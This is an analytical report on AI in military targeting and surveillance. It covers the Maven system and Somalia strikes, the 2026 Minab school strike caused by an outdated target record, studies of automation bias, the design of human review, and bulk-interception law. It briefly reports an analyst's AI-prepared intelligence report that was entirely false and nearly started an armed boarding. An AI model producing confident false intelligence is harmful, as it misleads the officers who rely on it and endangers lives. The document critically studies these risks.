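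It is unclear how much anyone used the software, since according to Manson, special operators in Somalia disconnected it. If they did so early and for long, many of the 153 strikes did not involve Maven, and the comparison mostly reflects other factors. However, the Maven team had trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, and its integration lead, Colin Carroll, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. She writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high." A military that regards a place as a testing ground may accept worse software there than elsewhere.

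The software was weak at the time. According to Manson, the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, where the training video came from. If they did, the models would have been as likely to miss civilians as to miss fighters.

### Who counts the dead

The comparison also depends on how well anyone can count civilian deaths in rural Somalia. Airwars' archive *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions killed 91 to 167 civilians in 37 incidents, while the US military confirms five deaths. Airwars includes an incident if the US military has admitted it or if at least two credible sources report it and American forces were probably active nearby. Counting every local allegation would raise the total to between 244 and 407.

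Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in only five strikes, all in one region, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. That is hard to reconcile with a total of five civilian deaths for the whole country. Experts told The Intercept that the relaxed targeting standards may also have led the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. If so, the official count of civilian deaths could fall even if the number of civilians killed stayed the same or rose.

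Airwars' figures are more complete, but if local reporting improved after 2017, recorded deaths would rise even if actual deaths did not. A single strike could also change the comparison. *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (Defense One, 2019) reports that a strike in the village of Illimey in early December 2017 allegedly killed five civilians, and that the military released no record of a strike on that date. If those five are among the 25 deaths in the "before" period, starting the "after" period a few weeks earlier would move a fifth of those deaths into the "after" count.

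A better comparison would hold the rules constant. Researchers could compare the nine months from March to December 2017, when the looser rules applied before Maven was in use, with the following nine months. But each period would contain few strikes, so chance would have an even larger effect. Researchers could also compare bases that received Maven early with bases that received it later, over the same months. If the bases had similar missions, this would separate the software's effect from the effect of a national policy change.

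Both designs depend on the Pentagon disclosing which strikes used AI, which it rarely does. The Intercept says this makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases. The headline of Shabibi's article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the order of events, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise. The counts support only the article's more careful conclusion, that there is no evidence that AI has reduced harm.

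### Minab, 28 February 2026

The Minab strike is much better documented. It was the deadliest reported strike of the Iran war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in southern Iran, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

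*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records that American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9:45 and that, according to the provincial governor, the school was hit an hour later. A resident told Amnesty International that staff began asking parents at about 10 to collect their children. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile hit. A third probably landed close by. Software analysing live video might have detected children in the yard between the missiles, but it is unknown whether anyone was watching or could still have stopped the later missiles.

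Counts of the dead range from at least 156 to 182. A UN fact-finding mission found that the attack killed at least 156 people, mostly children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026). Just Security gives at least 165, and Iranian authorities told the New York Times at least 175. Iranian state media counted 182, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Human Rights Watch reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some of them to details on body bags and caskets. This confirms that many of the listed people died, but not how many died in total.

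### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 somebody fenced it off from the base, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. The school painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated its walls in blue and pink. It also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with target data, still listed the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command reportedly used that record to produce the strike coordinates without checking that it was current. A preliminary US military inquiry concluded that US forces were probably responsible and that the outdated record caused the error.

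An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the people planning the strike. The Decoder, which relays this from the Los Angeles Times, says at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database. That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule.

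The mistake could have been found in the old satellite imagery, so the imagery's age cannot fully explain it. The imagery was reportedly seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. By then the fence had stood for at least two years, and an image from 2018 already shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Staff also reviewed the building several times without updating the record. Either nobody looked closely at the imagery, or someone looked at a school and accepted the existing label.

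Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings built into the target-development software to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike, The New Arab reports. The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

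The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). No member of these teams reviewed the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

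This weakens the argument that automation gives people more time to check. Automation can save time, but commanders decide how to use it. Central Command apparently used some of the time saved to lengthen its target list, while losing the staff who might have checked the targets. Because the military had planned the operation for months and a school stays in one place, lack of time is only a partial excuse.

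### What part did AI play?

Officials initially said an AI-assisted system was unlikely to have been the source of the error, according to Just Security. In September 2026, officials familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg, as relayed by Torpey, that staff had entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other candidates and that the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though it is not clear why.

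Both accounts can be true. The false label predated Maven and came from the DIA's database, but officers had less reason to check for old records themselves if they assumed that the platform had already done so.

The expectation that Maven would flag old records is harder to reconcile with CNN's report that officials ignored such warnings. The warnings may have appeared earlier, in a different program. Someone could then have dismissed them before the record reached Maven, where a second officer would have seen a ranked target and no warning. This is conjecture, and only the full review could confirm it.

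The evidence for the main claims varies in strength:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Preliminary US inquiry, video, missile fragments, UN mission |
| The DIA's record was out of date | Preliminary inquiry and satellite images |
| Officials bypassed warnings to check old records | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| Maven recommended the school as a first-day target | Unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
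| Some staff trusted Maven to find old records | Unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
| A language model proposed the school | Inference from reports that Claude helped suggest about 1,000 targets |
| Planners without AI would have spared the school | Inference |

The last claim could be true because a slower process would have produced a shorter target list for the first day, and a building beside a provincial naval base might not have been on it. But planners working by hand from the same record could also have chosen that building.

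The people giving these accounts have their own interests, since officials may prefer to blame a supplier's software and Palantir has reason to blame the data. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that Palantir "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both sides may be right about the software if it worked as intended but some users believed it did more.

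According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the UN mission rejected the possibility that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base, and concluded that the United States aimed at the school building. This is consistent with the outdated record, because planners can aim at a building while being wrong about what it is. The mission also found that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", which bears on legal responsibility.

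In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its own findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been all but complete for months. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections. A month after the elections on 3 November, the report had apparently still not been published.

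### How an old label passes through accurate software

A target record contains coordinates, a category such as "naval facility" and other details. Software that ranks targets takes the category as given. A naval facility near the Strait of Hormuz would rank high in an opening attack on Iran, so if a school were wrongly recorded as one, the software could apply its rules correctly and still put the school near the top.

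Later steps can make the record look better supported. An image detector would find a building at the right coordinates. Data fusion might attach radio signals from the base next door. Weapon-matching software would then choose a suitable missile, and the missile would hit within metres of the aim point. None of these steps checks whether the building is still military, though an officer could easily take their agreement as confirmation that it is. Just Security warns that a tool like Maven may have "laundered" the DIA's error into the strike plan by making it look like confident analysis.

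Accuracy tests may not reveal the problem either. If testers take their answer key from the same database, they will mark the software correct whenever it classifies the school as a naval facility.

Suppose one military building in 500 passes into civilian use each year. In a list of 1,000 targets, about 20 records would be wrong if nobody had checked them for ten years, compared with about two if someone had checked them all within the past year. A better ranking algorithm would not change either number, but faster software would let an air force act on more records in a day, so the same error rate would produce more mistaken strikes.

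These rates are invented, but old records are common. In the mid-2010s, target data for Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. The problem did not begin with AI. American planners reportedly relied on an outdated map when their aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

### Could software have caught it?

The Minab record was unusually easy to test, because public sources already identified the building as a school. Before a target goes on a strike list, software could:

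- check how long ago somebody last confirmed the building's use
- look up the coordinates on public maps for schools, clinics and places of worship
- compare a recent satellite image with the one behind the record, and mark new fences or entrances
- search every intelligence database for notes about the same place.

Any of the four would probably have flagged the school. Most of them only require linking databases and comparing coordinates and dates, without a neural network. The analyst had already found the change in 2019, so better detection would have added little if the result had gone into the same unconnected tool.

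Such a check would also raise false alarms. If the software flagged 90 percent of the 20 out-of-date records in the list of 1,000 targets, and 10 percent of the other records, it would raise 116 alerts, of which 18 would be correct. It would miss two out-of-date records. At half an hour per alert, the review would take 58 hours. A team of ten, the former size of Central Command's civilian harm team, could finish in a day, while the one person who remained would have needed more than a week.

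Public maps can be wrong, and an enemy who knew about the check could label a missile depot as a school. The software should therefore send a flagged target to a person instead of deleting it. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and highlight inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This is the best reported sign that software can prevent such strikes, although it comes from an unnamed source and includes no numbers.

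Another warning would not have helped at Minab if officials had dismissed it like the others. Software could instead keep an old record off the strike list until a named officer attached a recent image and confirmed what the building was used for. This would be harder to bypass than a warning, but it would delay strikes at the start of a war, when commanders most want speed.

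## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

Requiring a named officer to confirm every old record protects a school only if that officer notices when a record is wrong. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

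Automation bias can lead an officer to approve a strike on a fuel truck because software has labelled it a launcher (an error of commission), or to overlook a real launcher because the software did not flag it (an error of omission). The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than one's own judgment. But distrust is sometimes right. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false, and did not alert his superiors.

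*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a mistake that was caught late. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to prepare the report, which was entirely false. The military planned to board the ship, and its planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. One source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war".

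Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but the public accounts do not explain how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told him that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

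### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, then the world's most advanced air-defence system. Some writers on automation cite the case as evidence that people trust machines too little, and others as evidence that they trust them too much. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output, which would be algorithm aversion. According to Lawfare, Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and automation bias was a primary cause of the shootdown.

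Neither version fits the official record well. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Identification was the crew's job. Aegis collected accurate data, including the airliner's civilian transponder signal and its steady climb, but the crew reached a conclusion that contradicted this data.

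*The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), describes how this happened. An operator picked up a military transponder signal, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left, and attributed it to the airliner. A sailor then checked the flight schedule but did not find the flight, partly because it was 27 minutes late. When the captain asked about the contact, he used its original track number, 4474. The computer had since changed the airliner's number to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so the captain heard that the contact was descending.

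Three other people on watch also believed the aircraft was descending, but the investigation could not establish that they had concluded this independently. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had correctly judged the contact to be an airliner, but he did not pass this on because he assumed the radar on the Vincennes gave its crew a better picture than his own. This was the clearest case of misplaced trust in a machine that day, and it kept an independent opinion from the captain of the Vincennes.

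It is uncertain whether that opinion would have changed the outcome. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than five minutes to decide about the aircraft. The chairman doubted that correcting any single error would have stopped the captain from firing, and wrote that nobody can double-check every piece of data during combat. He recommended considering a display that would show whether a contact was ascending or descending.

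### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 to measure how often people follow wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022 as part of a survey in nine countries. All 702 had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds that had feedback and no time limit. Ten test rounds followed, each with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. Participants could see enough to work out the answer in the five easier rounds, but one feature was completely hidden in the five harder ones.

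After answering, participants received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. This source was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and its advice was either right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
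|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

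The paper does not explain why its two sets of switching rates differ. The lower rates probably cover only the five easier rounds. If half of the AI advice in those rounds was right, the published counts imply that cadets changed about 9.5 percent of their answers and the public about 14 percent, which is closer to the lower rates. If the lower rates do cover only the easier rounds, the public would have switched in about a third of the harder rounds and cadets in about a fifth. That makes sense because a hidden feature in the harder rounds left both groups less sure of their own answers. In both sets of rates, cadets switched about 40 percent less often than the public.

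The last two rows of the table differ because the upper one is a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The last row, which comes from a statistical model, is the better guide to what happens when a machine is wrong. Cadets followed the machine's mistakes about one time in 12, and the public between one time in six and one in five.

The cadets would probably have caught fewer than 11 mistakes in 12, because a reviewer can also make the same mistake as the machine independently. If cadets were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, their own first answer would have matched 23 of every 100 wrong identifications. They would have accepted another eight because of the advice, for a total of 31 missed. For the public, the same calculation gives 48 plus 18, or 66. Most of the missed mistakes would therefore come from reviewers' limited ability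 to do the task rather than from automation bias. The public's 52 percent accuracy in practice was hardly better than guessing, since there were only two possible answers.

Whether the advice came from a machine or a person made little difference. The public switched in 12.1 percent of cases after AI advice and 11.1 percent after human advice, and the cadets in 6.5 and 6.1 percent. The description of the adviser mattered more to the cadets, who switched in 8.5 percent of cases when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in real life if the testing was sound. But in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, so the cadets were relying on a description that had no bearing on whether the advice was correct.

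The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of cases in both groups. This figure is hard to interpret because it seems to count every time participants received correct advice and kept their answer, even if that answer was already right.

### What the experiment leaves open

The cadets were students rather than experienced officers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The public had taken the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because recognising an aircraft's shape does not depend on knowing about technology. They suggest, without claiming proof, that military training and experience with AI explain the cadets' better results. In the experiment, neither a participant's background in AI nor their practice score predicted how often they followed wrong advice.

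The task was also much simpler than reviewing a target, and nobody's life depended on the answer. Participants gave a first answer before receiving advice, whereas an officer who opens a target record sees the machine's label immediately. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants were never responsible for noticing something the adviser had failed to mention.

Its most important limit may be the quality of the advice, because an adviser that is wrong half the time gives people good reason to keep checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

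Better software makes checking less rewarding. If the software is wrong one time in ten, a reviewer who spends a minute on each item will come across a mistake every ten minutes on average. If it is wrong one time in 1,000, the average gap between mistakes is nearly 17 hours of work. Most people will probably have stopped looking carefully by then, and they would have been right to trust the machine on any single item. Accurate software may therefore need a better-designed review than inaccurate software does.

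### Israeli and American military personnel

The largest study of military personnel found no sign of excessive trust in targeting software. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

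The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes this as evidence of algorithm aversion and attributes "more thoughtful evaluations" to explanations. But people can be more willing to approve a strike without being better at recognising a wrong target. If explanations make people approve more of the machine's suggestions, they help when the suggestions are right and do harm when they are wrong. Shereshevsky himself stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

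Other work also casts doubt on the idea that soldiers simply obey software. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. The results suggest that people working with an AI system may sometimes ignore its data entirely. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The survey measured attitudes, but a cautious officer might still approve a wrong target at the end of a long shift.

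Participants in an experiment can reject advice without consequences. That may be why they behaved so differently from the Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, under a policy that let him adopt the machine's list. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would do little to correct it.

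### What fits into 72 seconds

Procedures also determine how long a reviewer has. At the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each person in a cell of 20 has 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people must agree on each one.

The table lists checks a reviewer might make on a building that software has proposed as a target. The times are assumptions, and some checks would take much longer in practice.

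| Check | Time | Does it use evidence other than the machine's? |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the marked building | 10 seconds | No |
| See when somebody last confirmed its use | 15 seconds | No, it is part of the same record |
| Look up the coordinates on a public map | 30 seconds | Yes |
| Compare a recent image with an older one | 1 minute | Yes, if the software used neither |
| Find out whether an intercept refers to this building | 5 minutes | Yes, if the reviewer goes back to the recording |
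| Watch an hour of video at eight times normal speed | 7.5 minutes | Yes, if the software has not already filtered it |

All six checks take about 14 minutes, so 20 people could fully review about 83 targets an hour. The cell would need 240 people to fully review 1,000 an hour. With only 20, reviewers would have 72 seconds per target, enough for the first three checks and little else. Checking the public map might have saved the school in Minab, but it would not reveal that a family had moved into an abandoned barracks.

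People may also use their limited time badly. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave volunteers 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline cases or on areas where they thought the AI was weak. The workshops had only four groups of three, and they were meant to help design better interfaces rather than to count missed errors.

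Reviewers need suitable evidence as well as time. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, doubts that people who double-check AI can catch every mistake, according to the institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*. A reviewer cannot read thousands of intercepts to check one conclusion. A summary is quicker to read, but if the same software wrote it, it may leave out whatever the software overlooked.

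### Checks that fail together

On 22 December 2024, another American cruiser with Aegis, USS Gettysburg, launched two missiles at two friendly Super Hornet jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One jet was destroyed, but its crew ejected safely. The jets had been mistaken for incoming threats, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

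The crew should have had several ways to notice the mistake. But the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft kept dropping out, and the equipment for identifying them showed old signals or none. The ship had reduced its own radar coverage to land a helicopter, and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. According to one account of the investigation, the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. The people on watch did not know which functions were working, so they relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed.

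A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group gave the first clear warning from outside the cruiser after noticing that one supposed missile was marked as friendly. This illustrates the value of a reviewer with a different view of the evidence, even if reviewing is not that person's main job.

A second reviewer catches more mistakes when working independently of the first. If software makes 100 mistakes and one reviewer misses 31 of them, as in the estimate for the cadets, an equally good, fully independent second reviewer would miss about ten of those 31. If the second reviewer looks at the same blurred picture, or sees that a colleague has already approved it, the number could stay close to 31. Two signatures on a target record are therefore weak evidence that mistakes were caught, unless it is clear what each reviewer looked at.

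### Designing a better review

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. In a targeting cell, a second analyst could record what a building is before seeing the software's label, and would also need evidence from another source. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* recommends corroborating an identification with other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, unless the software's certainty is close to 100 percent, and ideally even then. Independent verification has the best support of the remedies discussed here, but it is also the slowest.

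Showing reviewers how uncertain the software is would be cheaper, but the evidence for this is mixed. The West Point cadets responded to a description of how well tested their adviser was, while the public barely did. Romeo and Conti found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. RUSI adds that analysts and commanders must understand how the model arrived at both the target and its level of certainty. Engineers would also have to keep the uncertainty scores calibrated as conditions change.

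Commanders could also spend more time where a mistake would do most harm. The cell has 1,200 person-minutes each hour, so it could give 900 routine decisions 20 seconds each and the other 100 nine minutes each. Choosing those 100 is difficult. If the software ranks targets by its own confidence, a school listed as a naval facility will get 20 seconds. It would be safer to choose by facts that do not depend on the label, such as the age of the record, the number of people living nearby and whether the action is reversible.

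None of this shows how many mistakes a particular team misses, but supervisors could measure that by planting test cases. Suppose they add 20 records with known errors, such as a clinic labelled as a command post, to the 1,000 that the cell reviews each hour. This would take about 2 percent of the cell's time. If reviewers approved 31 of the 100 records planted over five hours, their true miss rate for such errors would probably be between 23 and 41 percent. Planted cases would also keep mistakes frequent enough for reviewers to keep looking for them. The software would have to remove every planted record before anyone could act on it, and the planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones. No targeting team seems to have published results from trying this.

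Planting errors among the alerts does not reveal targets the detector missed, so the cell would also have to check a sample of rejected images, as in the regional search for launchers. If it spent 1 percent of its time on this, at five seconds an image, it could check 144 images an hour, or about 3,500 a day. Without such a sample, it would have almost no chance of noticing that snow had halved the detector's recall.

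A reviewer who finds a mistake also needs the power to stop what follows. Faas and colleagues cite earlier work that lists four requirements for effective oversight: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own actions, and the motivation to do the job well. In the Red Sea, somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", but people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Officials also reportedly dismissed the warnings before the Minab strike. The Chinese ship escaped a boarding because someone who knew the report was false reached people who could still call off the operation.

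## What rules apply when only a machine reads bulk data?

A human reviewer can question only what software has passed on. Reviewers never see the records of most people whose calls or journeys are in an intelligence database, because a program examines those records and finds nothing of interest. People have long disagreed about whether a program's examination of someone's records affects that person. Depending on the answer, legal protection might start when an agency gathers the data, when software analyses it, or when a person sees a result.

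### When does the intrusion begin?

Richard Posner, then an American appeals judge, made the best-known case that privacy is invaded only when a person looks at the data. In a 2005 *Washington Post* article, he argued that machine sifting cannot invade privacy because "a computer is not a sentient being", and that it keeps most private data away from intelligence officers. Most email users already accept something similar, since few feel watched by the spam filter that processes all their messages. The philosopher Kevin Macnish later gave the example of someone who forgets a diary in a café. If a stranger returns it unopened, the owner has lost control of it for a while, but nobody has learned anything from it.

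Filtering can also expose far fewer people to human listeners. Suppose an agency has recorded a million phone calls, 100 of which mention a missile launcher, and its software makes mistakes at the same rates as the detector in the regional search for launchers. Officers would listen only to the calls that the software flagged, about 5,090 of the million.

But this comparison assumes that officers would otherwise have listened to every call. At three minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, so no agency would try. Without the filter, an agency might have tapped 50 suspects and listened to 100 calls from each. Officers would have heard about as many calls, but each would have involved a suspect. With the filter, 5,000 of the 5,090 calls they hear are false alerts, mostly from people nobody had reason to suspect.

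The case for protecting people from the moment their data is gathered rests on what the holder could do with it later. If the stranger in the café had copied the diary and locked the copy away unread, the owner could still reasonably object, because a new government might want to open it or a thief might steal it. Unit 8200's stored calls let officers go back to what someone had said before anyone suspected them. People may also become more cautious if they know an agency keeps everything. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, though his study can't show whether readers feared the storage itself or a person who might look. The weakness of this view is that it treats a locked archive much like one that officers search every day.

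Others argue that the analysis itself causes harm, because software can infer facts that nobody collected. For example, a phone's weekly stops at a cancer clinic can reveal an illness that its owner may have told no one about. Software can also act on such a result. If a score sends a traveller for questioning at every border, the traveller is harmed even if no officer ever learns what produced the score.

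Posner's argument works best for a filter that does one fixed task, keeps nothing and triggers no action. A spam filter comes close. The argument is weaker for a system that stores everything and can run a new search tomorrow, and it fails when software acts on its own findings. A rule that applies only once a human reads the data also protects people less as agencies automate more steps, even if the agencies learn just as much about them.

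### The Pentagon's two definitions of "collection"

American military rules once came close to Posner's view. Under the Pentagon's 1982 regulation, as The Intercept (2014) quotes it from an official document, information was "collected" only when an employee had received it for use in official duties and had taken some step showing an intent to use or keep it. Electronic data counted only once someone or something had processed it "into intelligible form", so on this reading an agency could record calls in bulk without "collecting" them.

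James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, defended a similar use of "collect" in 2013 by comparing the government's stored data to a library. He said collecting a book meant taking it off the shelf and opening it.

Modern software makes the word "intelligible" hard to apply. A search system can turn every call into an embedding, a list of numbers that no person can read, and still find the calls about launchers.

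The Department of Defense replaced these rules on 8 August 2016 with its *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2016). The new definition counts information as collected when a military intelligence organisation receives it, whether or not the organisation keeps it. It excludes information that only momentarily passes through the organisation's computers, and online material that an employee views without copying, saving or using it. The table shows how the two definitions would probably apply.

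| Situation | 1982 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| A server stores a million calls that nobody has opened | Not collected | Collected |
| Software turns the stored calls into embeddings and searches them | Unclear | Collected |
| A filter examines each call for a fraction of a second and discards it | Not collected | Probably not collected |
| An officer reads a web page without saving or using it | Probably not collected | Not collected |

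The change matters because other duties depend on whether information has been collected. A military agency normally has up to five years after collecting information about Americans to decide whether it may keep it permanently. Under the old definition, that period might never have started for an unopened recording. The manual also added rules for databases that several agencies share, possibly in response to the intelligence agencies' new common cloud, according to Lawfare.

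The filter in the third row remains a gap in the rules. It may examine more communications than any archive holds, yet the definition probably excludes everything it discards. That seems reasonable if the filter keeps nothing, but it could also update a count or a person's score before deleting the call. The manual's main protections also cover only "US persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents, so they would do almost nothing for the Pakistani phone users whom SKYNET scored.

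### Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom

The European Court of Human Rights rejected the idea that everything depends on a human reader. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, decided by its Grand Chamber in May 2021, rights groups and journalists challenged Britain's bulk interception of internet traffic. The court divided such interception into four stages:

1. the agency intercepts communications and the data about them, and keeps them at first
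2. software applies selectors, such as an email address, to what the agency has kept
3. analysts examine the selected material
4. the agency keeps and uses the final product, and may share it.

The court held that the right to private life applies at every stage, and that the interference grows from one stage to the next. If an agency intercepts communications and immediately discards part of them, the interference with the discarded part is not particularly significant. The need for safeguards is greatest at the end, when analysts examine a particular person's communications.

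The judges accepted that a state may intercept in bulk, provided that it has what they called end-to-end safeguards. An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, officials must assess at each stage whether it is necessary and proportionate, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards. National law must also set out:

- the grounds for bulk interception
- when an agency may intercept a person's communications
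- how it obtains authorisation
- how it selects, examines and uses material
- what precautions it takes when it shares material
- how long it may keep material and when it must destroy it
- how an independent authority supervises compliance
- how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards.

The British system of the time failed on three points. A minister, not an independent body, authorised interception. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of selector the agencies would use. Selectors linked to an identifiable person did not need prior internal approval.

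This framework is the most useful of those discussed here because, under it, an intrusion can occur before anyone looks at the data, but not every automated step is equally serious. However, the judges had in mind selectors such as email addresses. A program like SKYNET has no such list to approve, because it scores every phone on 80 features. The closest equivalent would be for an independent body to approve the features, the training examples and the alert threshold.

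Language models also make the second and third stages harder to tell apart. A model that reads the selected calls and writes a summary does part of what the court expected analysts to do, so it would make sense to apply the stricter safeguards from that point.

### British rules after 2024

Britain had by then replaced the law at issue with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The act also covers bulk personal datasets, such as a passport database. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ need a warrant to keep and examine such a dataset. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. These rules do not cover the Ministry of Defence's own intelligence staff.

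Parliament created a lighter procedure in 2024 for datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. Officials must consider the nature of the data, whether the people concerned made it public, and how widely others already know or use it. The head of an agency can authorise the dataset without a minister's approval, but a judicial commissioner must approve either that authorisation or the category to which the dataset belongs. Once a commissioner has approved a category, such as published news articles, the agency can add more datasets of that kind without seeking a commissioner's approval for each one. The government argued that agencies needed this partly to train machine-learning models, which can require thousands of datasets.

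The lighter procedure makes sense for an encyclopedia, but it is riskier when datasets that are harmless on their own reveal private details once combined. A list of company directors, a set of public photographs and a property register may each carry little expectation of privacy, but software that links them could show where a director lives and with whom.

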